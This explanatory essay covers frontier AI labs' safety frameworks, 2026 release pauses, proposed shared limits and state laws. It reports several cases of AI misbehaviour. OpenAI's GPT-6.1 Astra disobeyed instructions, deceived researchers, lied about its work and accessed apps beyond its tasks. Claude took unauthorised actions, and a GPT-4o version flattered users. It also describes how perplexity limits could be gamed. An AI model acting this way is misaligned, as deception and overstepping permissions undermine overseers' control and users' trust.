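A lab's safety framework lists a few dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and defines how capable a model must be for each to become serious. The lab tests new models against these thresholds, and when a model crosses one, the lab has to add matching safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Staff report on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, an internal group reviews the reports, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release it.

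In its first framework, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic (2026) says the framework made it build its filters for weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025. The early filters used a lot of computing and refused some harmless requests, so the framework did lead Anthropic to accept a commercial cost.

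The tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic says it has added the safeguards in such cases. A lab in more of a hurry could treat the same results as permission to launch.

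### Exceptions for careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

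Suppose OpenAI's filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Attackers will mostly use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strict filter will prevent less harm than before while still annoying its customers. If OpenAI weakened its filter to block 51%, it would still be stronger than the rival's, but an attacker who tried each model once would succeed about 75% of the time, up from about 51% with the strict filter. The condition about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

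Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is a useful check, because outsiders could then challenge its reasoning.

The February 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader exception, without conditions like OpenAI's. Google describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other labs do. Google reasons that some protections are much less useful if only one lab has them. For example, guarding a model against theft does little good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere.

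Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic argued that if careful labs stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also blamed slow government action and said a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

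The new policy contains promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

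The first two promises apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. None of the three requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a lab has the most to lose by waiting. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead with a risky model mainly on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar dangers. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors, must both approve such a decision. In other cases, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve the risk assessment themselves.

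Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and no longer expected safety to interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. This didn't restore the promise, since any company can do that, but Anthropic did pause later that year.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

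OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

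Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests measure whether a model does what people want, not how capable it is, so the decision to shelve the model seems to have depended more on staff judgement than on a published capability threshold.

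OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel. Companies won't keep paying for an agent that lies about its work or opens files without permission, and some might sue. But OpenAI has released flawed models before. In April 2025 it shipped a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although some of its expert testers thought something was wrong.

A shortage of chips is a weaker explanation. OpenAI had stopped accepting new $200 subscribers in September because GPT-6 Astra had strained its systems. But it could have replaced that model with GPT-6.1 Astra instead of running both, so cancelling the new version wouldn't have saved many chips unless it used much more computing power.

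The decision cost OpenAI more because Anthropic and then Google took first place on Arena's text ranking within days of it. OpenAI's revenue was about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised that by 5%, each month of delay cost around $170 million, a large sum but small compared with the company's $10.9 billion quarterly operating loss.

OpenAI also had other recent models to offer. GPT-6 Astra was a few weeks old, and the company had launched new Sol and Luna models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was at most about two months.

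For a time, Google and Anthropic didn't have to compete with a new OpenAI flagship. No published figures show how many customers, if any, they won as a result. Their launches that autumn would have attracted some of OpenAI's customers anyway.

### Anthropic delays its next model

By the start of September 2026, Anthropic had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). On November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, its chief executive announced further steps, which he presented in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as a first move towards rules he wants for every leading lab.

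Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

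Separately, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Some news reports treated the training delay and the release pause as a single six-week delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the models already on sale remain available.

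Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones if the new model advances the frontier. This addresses a danger that release rules miss, because a lab can hold a model back from customers and still use it for research. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it.

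### What the delays cost Anthropic

The pause in releases has the most direct cost, because Anthropic can't charge for models it hasn't released. If a paused model would have raised revenue by 2% from its third-quarter level, each day of delay would cost about $3.7 million. Anthropic hasn't announced which launches it delayed or for how long, so outsiders can't estimate the total.

The training delay could cost more. If the next model would raise revenue by 10% and arrives six weeks late, Anthropic loses about $770 million at its third-quarter sales rate. But the company may recover some of that time because its other research continues. It can also use the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers or improve existing models during the delay.

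One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned other work for those chips. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also given METR and other outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. If those evaluators confirmed that the run had been ready to start in November, the delay would be much stronger evidence that safety had overridden commercial pressure.

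The staff transfers are harder to explain away. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those people will still be doing other jobs in January, when the chips can return to pretraining.

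Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that it made an expensive accident less likely. Rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had also spread that weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

A reputation for caution can also help a lab commercially. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that rivals copy a practice once enough candidates cite it when turning them down. He calls this a race to the top. Anthropic also had a reputation to repair in November, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI company.

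Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also argues that racing for first place to set a good example makes everyone else race faster.

### Six weeks or three days

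Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario that Gan used, and thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

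The estimate is so low partly because Anthropic is continuing its other research. Staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods and then train a better model in January than they could have trained in November.

If Lifland is right, the delay gives society little extra time and rivals little chance to catch up. The delay's main benefit would be a better-protected and better-behaved model, which the estimate doesn't measure. It is too early to check whether rivals gained anything, because Anthropic announced the delay only days ago and its competitors haven't released the models that would show it.

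The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The second delay is longer because the waits add up over several generations of models.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates delays of about two months and of three and a half to five months, under the generous assumption that the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these figures are very uncertain.

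Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85.

### Limits that all labs would share

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement attributes companies' reluctance to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure" and calls on the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development.

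On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity.

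Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A better model that always gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected to a perplexity limit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

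A lab could also raise its model's measured perplexity by splitting text into longer tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of one in sixteen, its perplexity for that word is 4 when the word is two tokens with a probability of one in four each, but 16 when the word is one token. Measuring perplexity per character would fix that problem. Labs would look for other loopholes, because under a limit, unlike on a leaderboard, a lab that wants to continue training benefits from making its model look worse.

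Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, so the two labs disagree more about the measure than the goal.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement between labs to slow down could be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

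The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement. American law generally lets competitors make the same decision independently, so similar public statements aren't enough. The labs also kept releasing models that autumn, which makes it harder to argue that they had agreed to stop or that customers lost anything.

A written agreement between labs to delay releases would carry antitrust risk, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept the dangers of competition itself as a defence. Labs could more easily defend sharing test methods, because that needn't restrict what any of them sells.

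Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Legislation would avoid the problem, because labs that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power labs use for research, because it rewards them for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power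 and thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, which would probably require a deal with China.

So far the US government has relied mainly on voluntary promises. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could find out whether a lab had cut its tests short to meet a launch date, but the reported commitments don't include a minimum testing time.

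### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
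| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one can be illegal as well as embarrassing. But a lab can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also doesn't prohibit a lab from writing in exceptions that apply when its rivals are careless.

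SB 53 also requires a lab to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. xAI published its safety report on Grok 4 a month after launch, a delay that would now probably break the law. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation of its own law, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

None of the three laws sets a minimum testing period. A lab whose framework calls for a week of tests can comply by testing for a week, even if the most dangerous abilities would take two months to find.
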